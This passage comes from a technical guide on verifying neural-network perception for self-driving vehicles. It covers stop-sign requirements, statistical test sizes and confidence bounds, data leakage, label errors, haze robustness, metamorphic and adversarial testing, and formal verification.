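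The requirement can then apply to the vehicle's behaviour, which has the advantage that speed and distance are exact quantities. German traffic law requires a distance to the vehicle ahead that is "large enough" to stop safely if that vehicle brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a method for checking the decisions of a language model that drives, uses a formula for this distance that includes the car's reaction time. *ScenicRules* (2026) writes such requirements in signal temporal logic, which has an operator G for "at all times in an interval" and F for "at some time in an interval". A simple stop-sign rule could look like this, where *d* is the distance to the stop line in metres and *v* the speed in metres per second:

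$$G\big(0 < d < 5 \;\Rightarrow\; F_{[0,\,10]}\,(d > 0 \wedge v < 0.1)\big)$$

In words, whenever the car is less than 5 metres from the line, it must slow almost to a stop before the line within 10 seconds. A usable version would have to exempt a car that has already stopped and is moving off again. The logic also measures how badly a drive violates a rule, so rolling over the line at walking pace counts as less serious than crossing it at 50 km/h. Because rules can conflict, *ScenicRules* collects them in a rulebook with an order of priority, so that avoiding a cyclist can take precedence over stopping before the line.

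Behavioural requirements cannot be tested with open-loop benchmarks, which are the easiest to run. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) points out that these benchmarks only compare a planned path with an expert's, so they cannot reveal rule violations. It has a separate automatic checker for each traffic-sign rule. Testing behaviour gives one result per approach to a stop sign, whereas testing the detector gave 57 frames. A pass can also mislead, because the car may have stopped only because the car in front did. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) asks developers of end-to-end systems to record such counterarguments explicitly as "defeaters". Testing approaches with no other car ahead addresses this one.

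A team still needs a way to identify which behaviours to specify. *UniSTPA* (2025) derives requirements from unsafe control actions and the scenarios that cause them. These actions include those of the developers, such as optimising the network for fast cruising in a way that makes merging less safe, or validating it with too few complex motorway scenarios. Some of the resulting requirements therefore apply to training and testing, and a reviewer can check them without access to the network's internals.

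Narrow formal proofs are also possible. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a specification that requires a steering network to always predict a right turn if the image indicates one. The verifier needs numerical bounds on the inputs and outputs, so the result holds only for the input region those bounds define. Someone still has to argue that this region contains the right-turn images that matter. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that public evidence for end-to-end systems consists mostly of benchmark results and formal verification is far less developed.

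If a network also takes instructions in words, its requirements have to cover those instructions, such as a passenger saying "keep going" as the car approaches a stop sign. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models, which interpret both the scene and language and choose an action.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* predicts that practical systems will need run-time safeguards, with a separate mechanism to monitor or constrain the manoeuvres the network proposes. Such a monitor can be conventional software with an exact requirement, such as rejecting any path that crosses a stop line without stopping. But it can't apply that requirement without data on whether there is a stop sign. Unless a reliable map supplies this, the monitor needs its own sign detector, which needs requirements like SR1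 to SR3.

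## Statistical testing of the component on data

Once a requirement contains a number, such as the 95% of frames in SR1, a tester can check it on a sample. As in factory inspection, the tester draws cases at random, counts the failures and calculates how high the true failure rate could still be. The calculation takes minutes. Testers spend most of their effort, and make most of their mistakes, deciding what counts as a case and where the cases should come from.

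The usual order of steps is:

1. Define the population, meaning all the cases that the claim covers. For the stop-sign network, this could be every approach to a stop sign that the vehicle will make within its ODD.
2. Draw a verification set from that population, independently of the training data and of the people who built the network.
3. Label the set.
4. Divide it into strata, which are groups of cases that share a condition, such as heavy rain. A team that needs a minimum number of cases per stratum has to choose the strata before it collects the images.
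5. Write down the pass rule, including the number of failures allowed, before anyone runs the network on the set.
6. Run the network, count the failures and compute a confidence bound.

### Where the images come from

In Hawkins's example, the developers use about 52,000 camera images from German roads, covering 43 classes of traffic sign, and set aside 20% of each class for internal testing. Hawkins derives five data requirements (DRs) from the machine learning requirements. DR1 requires images that represent what the vehicle's camera will record. DR2 allows only signs found on UK roads. DR3 is the whole-sign rule for bounding boxes. DR4 requires the same number of samples for every sign in the UK traffic regulations, and DR5 requires samples for every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2.

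To check DR1, the developers compare the two cameras, which perform similarly and have the same resolution. For DR2, they remove images of signs that Britain doesn't use. The remaining German images still don't represent British roads. British signs are missing from the set, and because British traffic keeps left, most signs in British images are on the other side of the picture, with different things in front of and behind them. If the claim is about British roads, the verification set has to come from there.

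Hawkins requires people outside the development team to create the verification set. They also add images from the extremes of each range and combinations that experts consider especially hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. These images are good at exposing failures but aren't a random sample, so the tester should keep them in a separate set with its own pass rule and leave them out of the estimate of the overall failure rate.

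The verification set must also share nothing with the training data. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers at a carmaker about such overlaps. One had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. If a team randomly splits the video frames of a drive 80 to 20, about 96% of the test frames have a direct neighbour in the training data, so the network has already seen almost the same picture. Another engineer found recordings of one place driven in opposite directions, which look different as images but show the same scene.

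All six engineers who handled data or models had encountered data leakage, at work or in academic projects. The two system designers and two verification engineers couldn't recall a case of their own. Four people are too few to generalise from, but it would be worrying if the people who judge test results rarely see this problem.

Leakage usually shows up as results that are too good. One engineer became suspicious when a network did well in scenarios for which it had hardly any training data. A more systematic check uses a pre-trained network such as CLIP to extract features from every image, then searches for nearly identical pairs across the split. Mapping GPS positions shows which locations appear on both sides of the split. To prevent leakage, the engineers whom Babu and colleagues interviewed recommend splitting the data by time and place, and one wanted a fixed evaluation set from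 entirely different locations.

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, looked for documented evidence of nine safety properties in the publications behind widely used public datasets. They found partial evidence of independence between splits for KITTI and none for nuScenes or the Waymo Open Dataset. The splits may still be independent, since the study graded only the publications, but a developer who tests on these datasets has to check for overlap first.

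### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the network fails on a share *p* of the population and the tester draws *n* cases at random and independently. Each case passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The tester wants this to be at most a small number α for a network that is just at the permitted limit *p*:

$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

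The inequality reverses because ln(1 − *p*) is negative. For a limit of 5% and α = 0.05, the formula gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 cases without a failure. For a limit of one in 100,000, the tester needs 299,572. When *p* is small, the result is close to 3/*p*, which is easy to calculate mentally. For the earlier illustration's limit of one missed sign in 5,000, the tester needs 14,978 signs without a miss.

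At an α of 0.05, or 95% confidence, a network at or beyond the limit passes the test at most one time in twenty. The chance that a network that passed is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on how many bad networks the team submits.

Allowing no failures is hard on good networks. A network that misses 3% of signs satisfies a 5% limit, but it gets through 59 signs without a miss only 17% of the time. The remedy is a larger test that tolerates some failures. The exact binomial bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, then replaces the simple formula. After *k* failures in *n* cases, the upper bound *p*<sub>U</sub> is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly α:

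$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\alpha$$

Spreadsheets calculate it as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. With *k* = 0, it reduces to the zero-failure formula. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, a few possible pass rules are:

| Cases | Failures allowed | Chance that a network with 3% failures passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% |
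| 93 | 1 | 23% |
| 153 | 3 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 94% |

All four rules are about equally good at rejecting a network that is too weak. The largest test mainly reduces the developer's risk of rejecting a good one.

A component passes only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate, not just the measured rate, is below the limit. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested a stop-sign recogniser on the public German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. It missed 3.33% of the stop signs. If that were nine misses among 270 signs, the upper bound would be 5.7%, so the test would not show that the recogniser meets a 5% limit. Ninety misses among 2,700 signs would give the same rate but a bound of 4.0%, which is within the limit.

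These formulas need a yes-or-no result for each case, so they don't apply to the mAP in MLR1, which is not a share of cases. A tester can estimate the uncertainty of an mAP by bootstrapping, which means thousands of times drawing a new set of whole drives at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculating the mAP. Bootstrapping is unreliable when failures are very rare, because most of the redrawn sets contain the same few failures or none. This is another reason to test missed signs and false detections separately.

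### Why frames are not independent cases

The formulas also assume independent cases, but the frames of one sign tend to fail together, as with the sign behind the hedge. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect, where *m* is the number of frames per sign and *r* is the correlation between the results of two frames of the same sign:

$$D = 1+(m-1)\,r, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{D}$$

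A test set of 1,000 signs with 57 frames each, as in the earlier approach at 50 km/h, contains 57,000 frames. If *r* is 0.5, the design effect is 29, so these frames give only as much information as about 2,000 independent ones. The equivalent number would be 57,000 if *r* were 0, and only 1,000 if *r* were 1, because each sign's later frames would then add nothing to its first.

The design effect can change whether the network passes. Suppose the network misses 4.5% of the 57,000 frames, and SR1 allows 5%. Treating the frames as independent gives an upper bound of 4.6%, so the network passes. Including the design effect raises the bound to about 5.3%, and the network fails. To estimate *r*, the tester compares how much the miss rate varies from sign to sign with how much it would vary by chance.

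Abbaspour and colleagues give an example requirement for a real-world test set of at least 2,200 frames. If the frames were independent and the network failed on none of them, the failure rate would be below 0.14% at 95% confidence. But the 2,200 frames could come from approaches to just 39 signs, and detecting all 39 would only show, at the same confidence, that the network misses fewer than 7.4% of signs. A requirement on the size of a test set should therefore specify the number of signs or drives as well as frames.

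Counting signs avoids estimating *r*, but signs can form clusters too. Thirty approaches on one foggy morning are all affected by the same fog, and a test car that passes the same junction every day keeps meeting the same sign. The tester should treat everything that shares a likely cause of failure as one cluster, which is often a whole drive or neighbourhood.

### Reducing 1,728 combinations

To show a failure rate below 5% in each of the 1,728 combinations in MLR2, a tester would need 59 images per combination, or 101,952 images of stop signs. Hawkins's whole collection has about 52,000 images, roughly 1,200 per class, so it averages less than one stop sign image per combination. If DR5 applies to every class, even one image per combination would require 74,304 images.

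Even with 101,952 independent images, a tester couldn't reliably judge the combinations one by one. A zero-failure rule would reject a network that fails on one image in 1,000 under all conditions, because the network would fail at least once in about 99 of the 1,728 combinations. A network that fails on 5% of images under all conditions would still pass in about 84 combinations by chance.

So the team has to drop or merge combinations and justify each decision. For example, darkness with glare from the sun looks impossible, and dropping darkness with any glare angle would remove 432 combinations. But oncoming headlights also cause glare, so the team can justify dropping these combinations only if it defines glare as sunlight and tests headlights separately.

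Other combinations may lie outside the ODD. If the vehicle doesn't drive itself in high fog, the team can drop another 324 combinations, which leaves 972. But the vehicle must then recognise high fog reliably, so the team has replaced one perception requirement with another that it also has to test.

Rarity alone is a poor reason to drop a combination. A combination that occurs in one approach in 100,000 can add at most one miss per 100,000 approaches, even if the network always fails there. A team could accept that if the limit is one miss in 5,000. But a thousand such combinations together make up 1% of all approaches and could add misses at fifty times the permitted rate, so the team has to add up the frequencies of all the combinations it drops.

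Merging "none" and "low" rain is reasonable if light rain hardly changes the image and the network did equally well in both conditions during development. The team must decide whether to merge them before it sees the verification results, since otherwise it could merge a weak group with a strong one to make the average pass. Merging also weakens the claim, which then covers the mixture of the two conditions rather than each one separately.

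Testing conditions in pairs reduces the number of images much further. Sahu and Carlan use *k*-projection coverage, which measures how many of the possible combinations of any *k* features occur in the data. With *k* = 2, the table in MLR2 has 183 pairs of values, such as high fog with a damaged sign. About twenty well-chosen combinations cover all the pairs, so 59 images of each combination come to roughly 1,200 instead of 101,952. This assumes that failures depend on one or two conditions at a time. Hawkins's experts worried about three at once (fog, a partly hidden sign and low light), so a team should add such combinations by hand.

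Sahu and Carlan point out that a high coverage figure can also mislead, because one image is enough to mark a combination as covered. And coverage counts only the conditions that somebody listed. Their second case study tested a network that marks railway tracks in images. The test data contained 712 of 714 label pairs (99.7%) but no fog. When they added artificial fog, the network's score fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. Their stop-sign recogniser missed 32.6% of the signs in artificial snow, nearly ten times as many as before. MLR2 doesn't list snow, so a test of all 1,728 combinations wouldn't have revealed this.

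### Classes taken from the network itself

People naturally group inputs by conditions such as rain and fog, but the network may divide them quite differently. Researchers at the University of Bremen and their co-authors have tried to derive equivalence classes from the trained network. Their application is a camera system that detects obstacles in front of driverless freight trains.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, approximate the layers of the network by smooth functions so that they can follow the output as an image gradually changes. Two obstacle images belong to the same class if one can be continuously transformed into the other without changing the output. The images that the network classifies as obstacles form several separate regions, each of which is one class.

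The tester then draws random obstacle images until every class has come up at least once. Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector's problem, after people who collect a full set of coupons. If an image falls into class *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and there are ℓ classes, the expected number of draws is:

$$E(X)=\int_0^\infty\Big(1-\prod_{i=1}^{\ell}\big(1-e^{-p_i x}\big)\Big)\,dx$$

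The rarest classes largely determine this number. A class that comes up once in 10,000 images takes 10,000 draws on average to appear for the first time. If many images of real obstacles fit none of the known classes, the developers retrain the network, derive the classes again and repeat the test.

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) worked through an example with assumed probabilities and with classes that also cover the network's mistakes. They expected to need 52,617 images to reach every class once, and in their simulations 90,000 were always enough. With five samples of 90,000 images, or 450,000 in total, they could show with 99.9% confidence that the rate of missed obstacles, assumed to be 2%, was below about 2.1%. Plain random testing needed about 370,000 images for a margin of 0.1 percentage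 points at the same confidence.

The class-based test therefore needs more images than the plain one. Peleska and colleagues think the extra images are worthwhile because a random sample alone doesn't show which parts of the network the test has exercised. They also estimate that any class the test overlooked would account for at most one image in 100,000. But the zero-failure formula gives a similar bound without any classes. If something never occurs in 450,000 independent images, its frequency is below about seven in a million, at 95% confidence.

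The classes add an argument about the inside of the network, but it isn't yet clear how useful that is. A sample can reach every region of the network and still differ from what trains encounter on the track. Retraining changes the regions, so the analysis has to start again. The results so far are calculations, and tests on real railway images remain future work.

### Wrong labels

Hawkins assumes mostly manual labelling and warns that errors become more likely as the team grows and working habits diverge. Staff therefore receive training before they start, and someone checks a random sample of the labelled boxes. Hawkins doesn't give a sample size, but the zero-failure formula applies here too. If 299 randomly chosen boxes contain no labelling error, the error rate is below 1% at 95% confidence.

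A label error rate of 1% is far too high for testing a strict requirement. Suppose a test set has 15,000 objects labelled as stop signs, but 150 of them are something else. A perfect network would reject those 150 and be scored as missing 150 signs. A network that just meets a limit of one miss in 5,000 would actually miss about three.

Reviewing every case where the network and the label disagree reveals these errors, but it misses any that the labels and the network share. Correcting labels only in these cases can therefore make the network look better than it is. To find shared errors, a second person should label a random part of the set without seeing the existing labels or the network's output.

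With two labellers, we can also roughly estimate how many signs both missed. Suppose the first finds 950 signs, the second finds 940, and 900 of these are the same. The second labeller found 94.7% of the first one's signs, so the images probably contain about 940/0.947, or 992 signs. Together the two found 990, so they both missed about two. The real number missed is probably higher, because signs that one person overlooks tend to be difficult for the other too.

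Other checks on a dataset need no judgement about the images. Abbaspour and colleagues apply equivalence classes and boundary values to the dataset. One of their requirements is at least 10,000 images, all annotated, so a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated fails. Another is that pedestrians in the dataset are at most 70% hidden, which they test with values such as 69.9%, 70.0% and 70.1%. These techniques work because a count and a percentage are exact variables. Such tests catch unannotated images, but they don't show that 10,000 images are enough or that the boxes are in the right place. Abbaspour and colleagues found no quantified label audit for the public datasets KITTI, nuScenes or Waymo.

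### When the test mix differs from the road

DR4 requires equal numbers of every sign, so Hawkins's developers combine several rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed limit signs. This helps training, because a network learns a class badly from few examples. Hawkins warns against balancing the verification data in the same way, and a calculation shows why.

Suppose half the test images contain a stop sign. The network finds 95% of the signs and reports a sign in 1% of the images without one, so 99% of its detections are correct. On the road, perhaps one frame in 1,000 contains a stop sign. Out of 100,000 frames, the same network then finds 95 of 100 signs and makes 999 false detections, so only about 9% of its detections are correct. Precision depends on the share of images that contain a sign, and so does the mAP in MLR1. A score of 0.90 on balanced images therefore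 doesn't necessarily hold on the road.

The tester can correct for the mix by weighting each stratum *h* with its share *w<sub>h</sub>* of the operational profile:

$$p=\sum_h w_h\,p_h$$

If a network misses 10% of signs in high fog and 0.1% elsewhere, a test set with a quarter of its images in high fog gives a miss rate of 2.6%. If high fog occurs in only 1% of real approaches, weighting the results to match gives a rate of 0.2%. A large difference between the weighted and unweighted rates shows that the mix of conditions in the test set matters, and the tester should then report both.

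Even with weighting, the overall miss rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose a network misses 50 of 10,000 signs, or 0.5%, and 40 of the misses are among the 200 signs with faded paint. It misses one faded sign in five and one in 980 of the others. If "faded" wasn't among the strata, testers will find this difference only by looking through the 50 misses for what they have in common.

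A weakness found in this way needs to be tested again on new images, because about five in a hundred groups will look weak at the 5% level by chance. Small groups can also look better than they are. If the component misses none of twelve faded signs, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of 22% on such signs.

### Using the same test set again

A test set becomes less useful each time its results influence the network. In Hawkins's example, the developers train many candidate networks and use the internal test data to choose among them. The chosen network's score on those data is partly luck, so verification has to use a different set.

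The same thing happens when a team keeps returning to the verification set. Suppose 20 networks each fail on exactly 5% of cases. None of them should pass the 59-case test, but each has a 4.8% chance of passing. If their errors fall on unrelated cases, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. A team that plans 20 attempts in advance can divide α by 20, which raises the number of cases needed only from 59 to 117. But no such correction works once developers have studied the failed images and trained on similar ones, because they have fitted the network to the test.

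An engineer interviewed by Babu and colleagues described another way evaluation data can lose its independence. The team kept re-splitting its data until training had used every image. A fixed evaluation set prevents this, but people can still select networks by their score on it, which gradually makes the score less reliable. A team can detect this by drawing a fresh set from the same population and checking whether the network does clearly worse on it. Teams can slow the problem by limiting who sees the individual results, and they should keep some data unopened for the final test.

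### Synthetic images for rare conditions

Hawkins's developers found too few images with heavy rain. They filled the gaps with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. They checked a random sample of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy. The verification set also contains altered images where real ones were impossible to get.

Synthetic images fill a table quickly, so it is easy to overestimate them. Fifty-nine foggy versions of one photograph show 59 kinds of fog but only one sign in one place, so for most purposes they are a single case. If the same software made the rain in the training and verification images, the network may have learned to cope with only that software's rain, in which case it would pass the test but fail in a real downpour.

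A failure on a synthetic image is more informative than a pass, provided that the image is realistic. The 32.6% of signs missed in artificial snow is a good reason to record signs in real snow, although the miss rate there may be quite different. Sahu and Carlan also generated images to trigger patterns of neuron activity that the original test data had not produced. The recogniser missed 98.33% of the stop signs in these images, but nobody knows whether a camera would ever record such images. Sahu and Carlan leave open whether synthetic test data can replace collected data.

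A team can check its synthetic images against real ones in any condition where it has both. If the network misses 2% of signs in real medium rain and 2% in synthetic medium rain, the synthetic images of heavy rain become more credible, though the comparison needs enough real signs to tell 2% from 6%. If the two rates differ widely, the synthetic images can still help find weaknesses, but the tester should leave them out of the confidence bound.

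## Robustness testing: how much disturbance the component tolerates

In a robustness test, the tester takes images that the network handles correctly and gradually degrades them until the network no longer meets its requirement. The tester chooses a disturbance that belongs to the ODD, such as fog, and a formula that adds it to an image at any strength. The tester then compares the strength at which the network fails the requirement with the conditions the vehicle will meet on the road. This comparison is the hardest step, because the formula usually measures strength on a scale from 0 to 1, which weather reports don't use.

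Testing a network on collected images gives a failure rate, with a confidence bound, for the conditions in those images. A robustness test shows how much worse the conditions can get before the network fails, including conditions too rare to collect images of.

### The haze test on the stop-sign network

Hawkins regards fog as particularly difficult for the camera in his example. To test the aim in MLR2 of matching a competent human driver in fog, he adds artificial haze to the images, using a method that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe in *DeepCert*. The chosen network, Model 3b, keeps the required mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

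DeepCert mixes the colour *x* of each pixel with a haze colour *C*:

$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,C$$

At a haze level ε of 0 the image is unchanged, and at 1 it is a single uniform colour. At 0.5, every colour difference in the image is halved, including the difference between the red of a stop sign and its white letters.

For each image, DeepCert searches for the level at which the network's answer becomes wrong. It tests 0.5 first, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and keeps halving the interval. After nine steps, the interval is narrower than 0.002. The network's accuracy at a given level is the share of images it still classifies correctly. This method works for a classifier, which is right or wrong about each image. But mAP is calculated over a whole set of images, so the tester has to add the same haze to all of them and recalculate the score. Hawkins doesn't describe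 how he adapted the method.

Paterson and colleagues used DeepCert to test six networks that classify small images of German speed-limit signs into seven classes. The network that was most accurate without haze (98.8%) did worse than another (98.4% without haze) at haze levels above about 0.7, so a ranking based on clear images can be wrong for fog. The 50 km/h class seemed almost immune to haze only because both of these networks label a blank image as a 50 km/h sign. A haze test for stop signs therefore also needs images without any sign. Otherwise, a network that reports stop signs by default in thick fog will look robust.

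An average can also hide signs that a network misreads at low disturbance levels. The second network could no longer read some signs of one class at low haze levels, although the first network still classified them correctly. A tester should look at the images with the lowest limits and check what they have in common.

The halving search can miss failures at low levels because it assumes that a network that fails at one level also fails at every higher level. For one photograph from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small images, a simple network was wrong at haze levels from about 0.07 to 0.15, right at 0.18 and wrong again at 0.365. A search that starts at 0.5 and finds the network correct at 0.25 never tries levels below 0.25, so testing reported a limit of 0.365. A formal verification tool found the failure at 0.0723. A tester could also have found it by testing in steps of 0.01, but this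 would have taken 100 altered images instead of nine.

### From a haze level to metres of visibility

Hawkins doesn't convert the haze level of 0.5 into a distance, but a standard formula for light in fog makes this possible. Meteorologists define visibility *V* as the distance over which a beam of light loses all but 5% of its strength. If the fog is even, the haze on an object at distance *d* is:

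$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{\,d/V}$$

The visibility that corresponds to a level of 0.5 therefore depends on the distance to the sign. It is 346 metres for a sign 80 metres away, but only 86 metres for a sign 20 metres away. The following table applies the formula to the 80 metres in SR1. The last column gives the highest speed from which the car can stop at the sign if it first detects it at a haze level of 0.5. As before, the car takes one second to register the sign and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared.

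| Visibility | Haze on a sign 80 m away | Distance at which the haze is 0.5 | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 346 m | 0.50 | 80 m | 64 km/h |
| 200 m | 0.70 | 46 m | 46 km/h |
| 100 m | 0.91 | 23 m | 31 km/h |
| 50 m | 0.99 | 12 m | 20 km/h |

If "high" fog means visibility below 100 metres, the haze test does not show that the network meets its requirement at a distance of 80 metres in high fog. A developer could respond by limiting the ODD to visibility above 346 metres or by making the car slow down in fog.

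The conversion is approximate, partly because cameras usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale, whereas the fog formula applies to the light itself. DeepCert also uses one haze level for the whole image, so the road just ahead of the car gets as much haze as a sign 80 metres away. If the tester knows the distance for each pixel, for example from a lidar scan of the same scene, they can use the fog formula to set each pixel's haze level separately.

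Hawkins reports no measurements of drivers, so the test doesn't support the comparison with a competent driver. The definition of visibility uses a contrast of 5%, which is roughly the least at which people can make out a large dark object and corresponds to a haze level of 0.95. Recognising a stop sign takes more contrast, so the limit for drivers is probably lower than 0.95, but it could easily be higher than 0.5. If drivers still recognise stop signs at 0.7, the network is worse than they are.

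### Standard sets of corrupted images

Many researchers test robustness with ready-made collections of altered images. These collections follow the example of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It contains photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and frost, each at five fixed strengths. Because different laboratories use the same images, their results are comparable.

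The main weakness of ImageNet-C is that its levels of disturbance are fixed. Hu and colleagues compared these levels with the range of changes that people tolerate, and found that they stop short of the limit for noise, poor focus and frost but exceed it for brightness. This mismatch can change which network ranks highest. On CIFAR-10 images with the collection's standard levels of JPEG compression, a network called RLAT came first of seven, with 99.1% accuracy. Over the wider range that people tolerate, it came fifth, with 94.4%.

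For a vehicle, the tester should derive the disturbance strengths from the ODD, as in the fog table. A standard collection of disturbances is still useful for a first comparison of candidate networks.

Lidar needs its own disturbances because fog affects a scan differently from a camera image. Fog weakens the returning pulses until some points disappear, and droplets near the sensor create false points. The laser light also has to cross the fog twice. If half the light from a sign 80 metres away reaches the camera, only about a quarter of a laser pulse survives the round trip, assuming that fog weakens both kinds of light equally. To compare a camera with a lidar in the same fog, a tester therefore has to calculate both disturbances from the same visibility, since "level 3" on two separate scales may describe quite different weather.

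### Measuring how much people tolerate

Hu and colleagues set their thresholds by experiment. They showed each participant a photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and asked whether the photograph contained a car. For each of eight kinds of change, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs, and five people judged each photograph. No participant saw both versions of a photograph. The main experiment produced 80,000 judgements.

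The strength setting of an image filter is a poor common scale because brightening can help people with a dark photograph but hinders them with an overexposed one. Hu and colleagues therefore scored each altered picture as 1 minus the share of the original's visual information that survives in it. Changes that are invisible or improve the picture score 0. They sorted the pictures by this score and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals.

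For accuracy, the limits ranged from 0.48 for shifted colours to 0.98 for poor focus. They depend on the images as well as the disturbance, so a developer can't copy them into a requirement for stop signs. For example, the frost limit of 0.84 given earlier is for ordinary photographs, but the limit was 0.61 on the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under artificial noise, with an upper bound of about 1.45 points. But the pass rule allows no loss, so even a network that performs exactly as well on altered images as on the originals would pass only about one time in twenty. A usable requirement needs a small allowance that the safety engineers justify in advance. With an allowance of 1.5 points, ResNet50 would have passed this test.

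The eight kinds of change don't include fog, so these measurements can't show whether Hawkins's 0.5 is good enough. To find out, a tester could show drivers short clips of approaches to stop signs at several visibilities, mixed with clips that contain no stop sign, and have them press a button as soon as they recognise a sign. The tester would run the network on the same clips, then compare the distances at which the drivers and the network recognised each sign, and their rates of missed signs and false alarms. Using clips would also avoid the lenient limits that come from testing with single pictures.

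### Tests that need no labels

When a tester alters an image, its label usually stays valid, but someone still has to label the original. A metamorphic test needs no label because it checks a relation between the outputs for two related inputs. The invariants described earlier, such as "a small shift must not change the class", are the simplest such relations.

Other relations require the output to change in a particular way. If the tester moves the content of an image 20 pixels to the right, the bounding box must also move 20 pixels to the right. If a network estimates distance from a sign's size, then doubling the size of the sign in the image should halve the estimate. These relations can detect a network that always gives the same output, which would pass every test that requires the output to stay the same. A relation for a steering command needs a tolerance. For example, light rain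 may change the steering angle by at most one degree.

The expected relation between a change to the image and the change in the output has to hold on real roads, and it is easy to choose one that doesn't. Mirroring an image should mirror a pedestrian's bounding box, but a mirrored stop sign has its word back to front and is no longer a valid sign. Darkening an image must not change the output, unless the image becomes so dark that nobody could see the sign.

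If a valid relation says that two answers must match and they don't, at least one of them is wrong. This gives a lower bound on the errors without any labels. If *e*<sub>1</sub> is the error rate on the originals, *e*<sub>2</sub> the error rate on the altered images and *m* the share of pairs whose answers differ, then:

$$e_1 + e_2 \ge m$$

Suppose a tester takes 10,000 unlabelled road images, adds light rain, and finds that the network changes its answer in 300 of them. The error rates on the original and rainy images then add up to at least 3%, so at least one of them is 1.5% or more. There is no corresponding upper bound, because the network can give the same wrong answer for both versions of an image.

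The prediction-preservation requirement of Hu and colleagues is a metamorphic test whose limit comes from human observers. When they changed the brightness, ResNet50 gave the same answer for 99.37% of the images, short of the required 100%. Its accuracy in a labelled test over the same range fell by only 0.39 percentage points, from 99.56% to 99.17%. The share of changed answers (0.63%) is larger than the loss of accuracy because some changes turn a wrong answer into a right one. The comparison is rough, since the figures come from random samples. Still, a tester may want both measures, because in a car a detection that comes and goes with the brightness can disturb the tracking software even if the average accuracy barely changes.

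### Worst-case changes

Fog and noise alter an image without regard to the network. An adversarial perturbation is a change that somebody has calculated to make the network fail. The usual definition allows each colour value to change by at most a small amount ε, and asks whether any image within these limits gets a different answer:

$$\text{find } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } F(x') \neq F(x)$$

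The standard attack, projected gradient descent, uses the same mathematics as training. It calculates how the network's error depends on each colour value, moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error, brings any value outside the permitted range back into it, and repeats. A successful attack gives the tester a concrete failure. Only a proof can rule failures out, because a better attack may succeed where this one didn't.

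The latest figures come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on the annual competition for verification tools. It describes networks trained specifically to resist such changes. One of them classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a tool proved that the answer stays correct under any change of at most 2 steps on the usual scale of 255. The tool reached no decision within 1,000 seconds for another 6.6%. By subtraction, about 11% of the images get a correct answer that a change of this size can make wrong.

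Training a network to resist larger changes lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. A network of the same design, trained for changes of 8 steps, classifies only 57.2% of the unaltered images correctly, and 35.5% are proven to stay correct under such changes. Carmakers would not accept a sign detector with such low accuracy in clear weather.

These limits do not measure robustness to weather. White haze at a level of 0.5 changes a black pixel by about 128 steps, far outside a limit of 2 or 8. Paterson and colleagues found that worst-case limits and haze tolerance can rank networks differently. For one speed-limit sign, two networks had the same worst-case limit, but one tolerated haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. For another sign, the network with the lower worst-case limit tolerated more haze.

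Worst-case tests are more relevant to deliberate attacks, such as stickers designed to hide a sign from cameras. Even then, the mathematical limit on the disturbance describes the attack poorly, because a sticker changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the rest unchanged. A tester checking for sticker attacks should restrict the changes to an area on the sign and check the result with printed stickers at several distances.

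### What a formal proof covers

A formal verification tool takes a network, an exactly defined set of inputs and an exact statement about the output. It proves the statement for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. For haze, Paterson and colleagues use the tool to check whether any level between 0 and a chosen maximum makes some wrong class score at least as high as the right one. If none does, the network classifies that image correctly at every level in the range, including those between the levels a tester would try.

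Most current tools calculate bounds layer by layer. In an invented example, two neurons both pass on the haze level, which lies between 0 and 1. The lead of the right class over the wrong one is the first neuron minus the second, plus 0.5, so it is always 0.5. But a tool that tracks only the range of each neuron has to allow for the first being 0 while the second is 1, so it calculates a lead between −0.5 and 1.5 and can't prove that the right class always wins. If it splits the haze range into quarters, it calculates a lead between 0.25 and 0.75 for each quarter, which completes the proof. Real tools use tighter bounds, but they also have to split, and the number of cases can double with every split.

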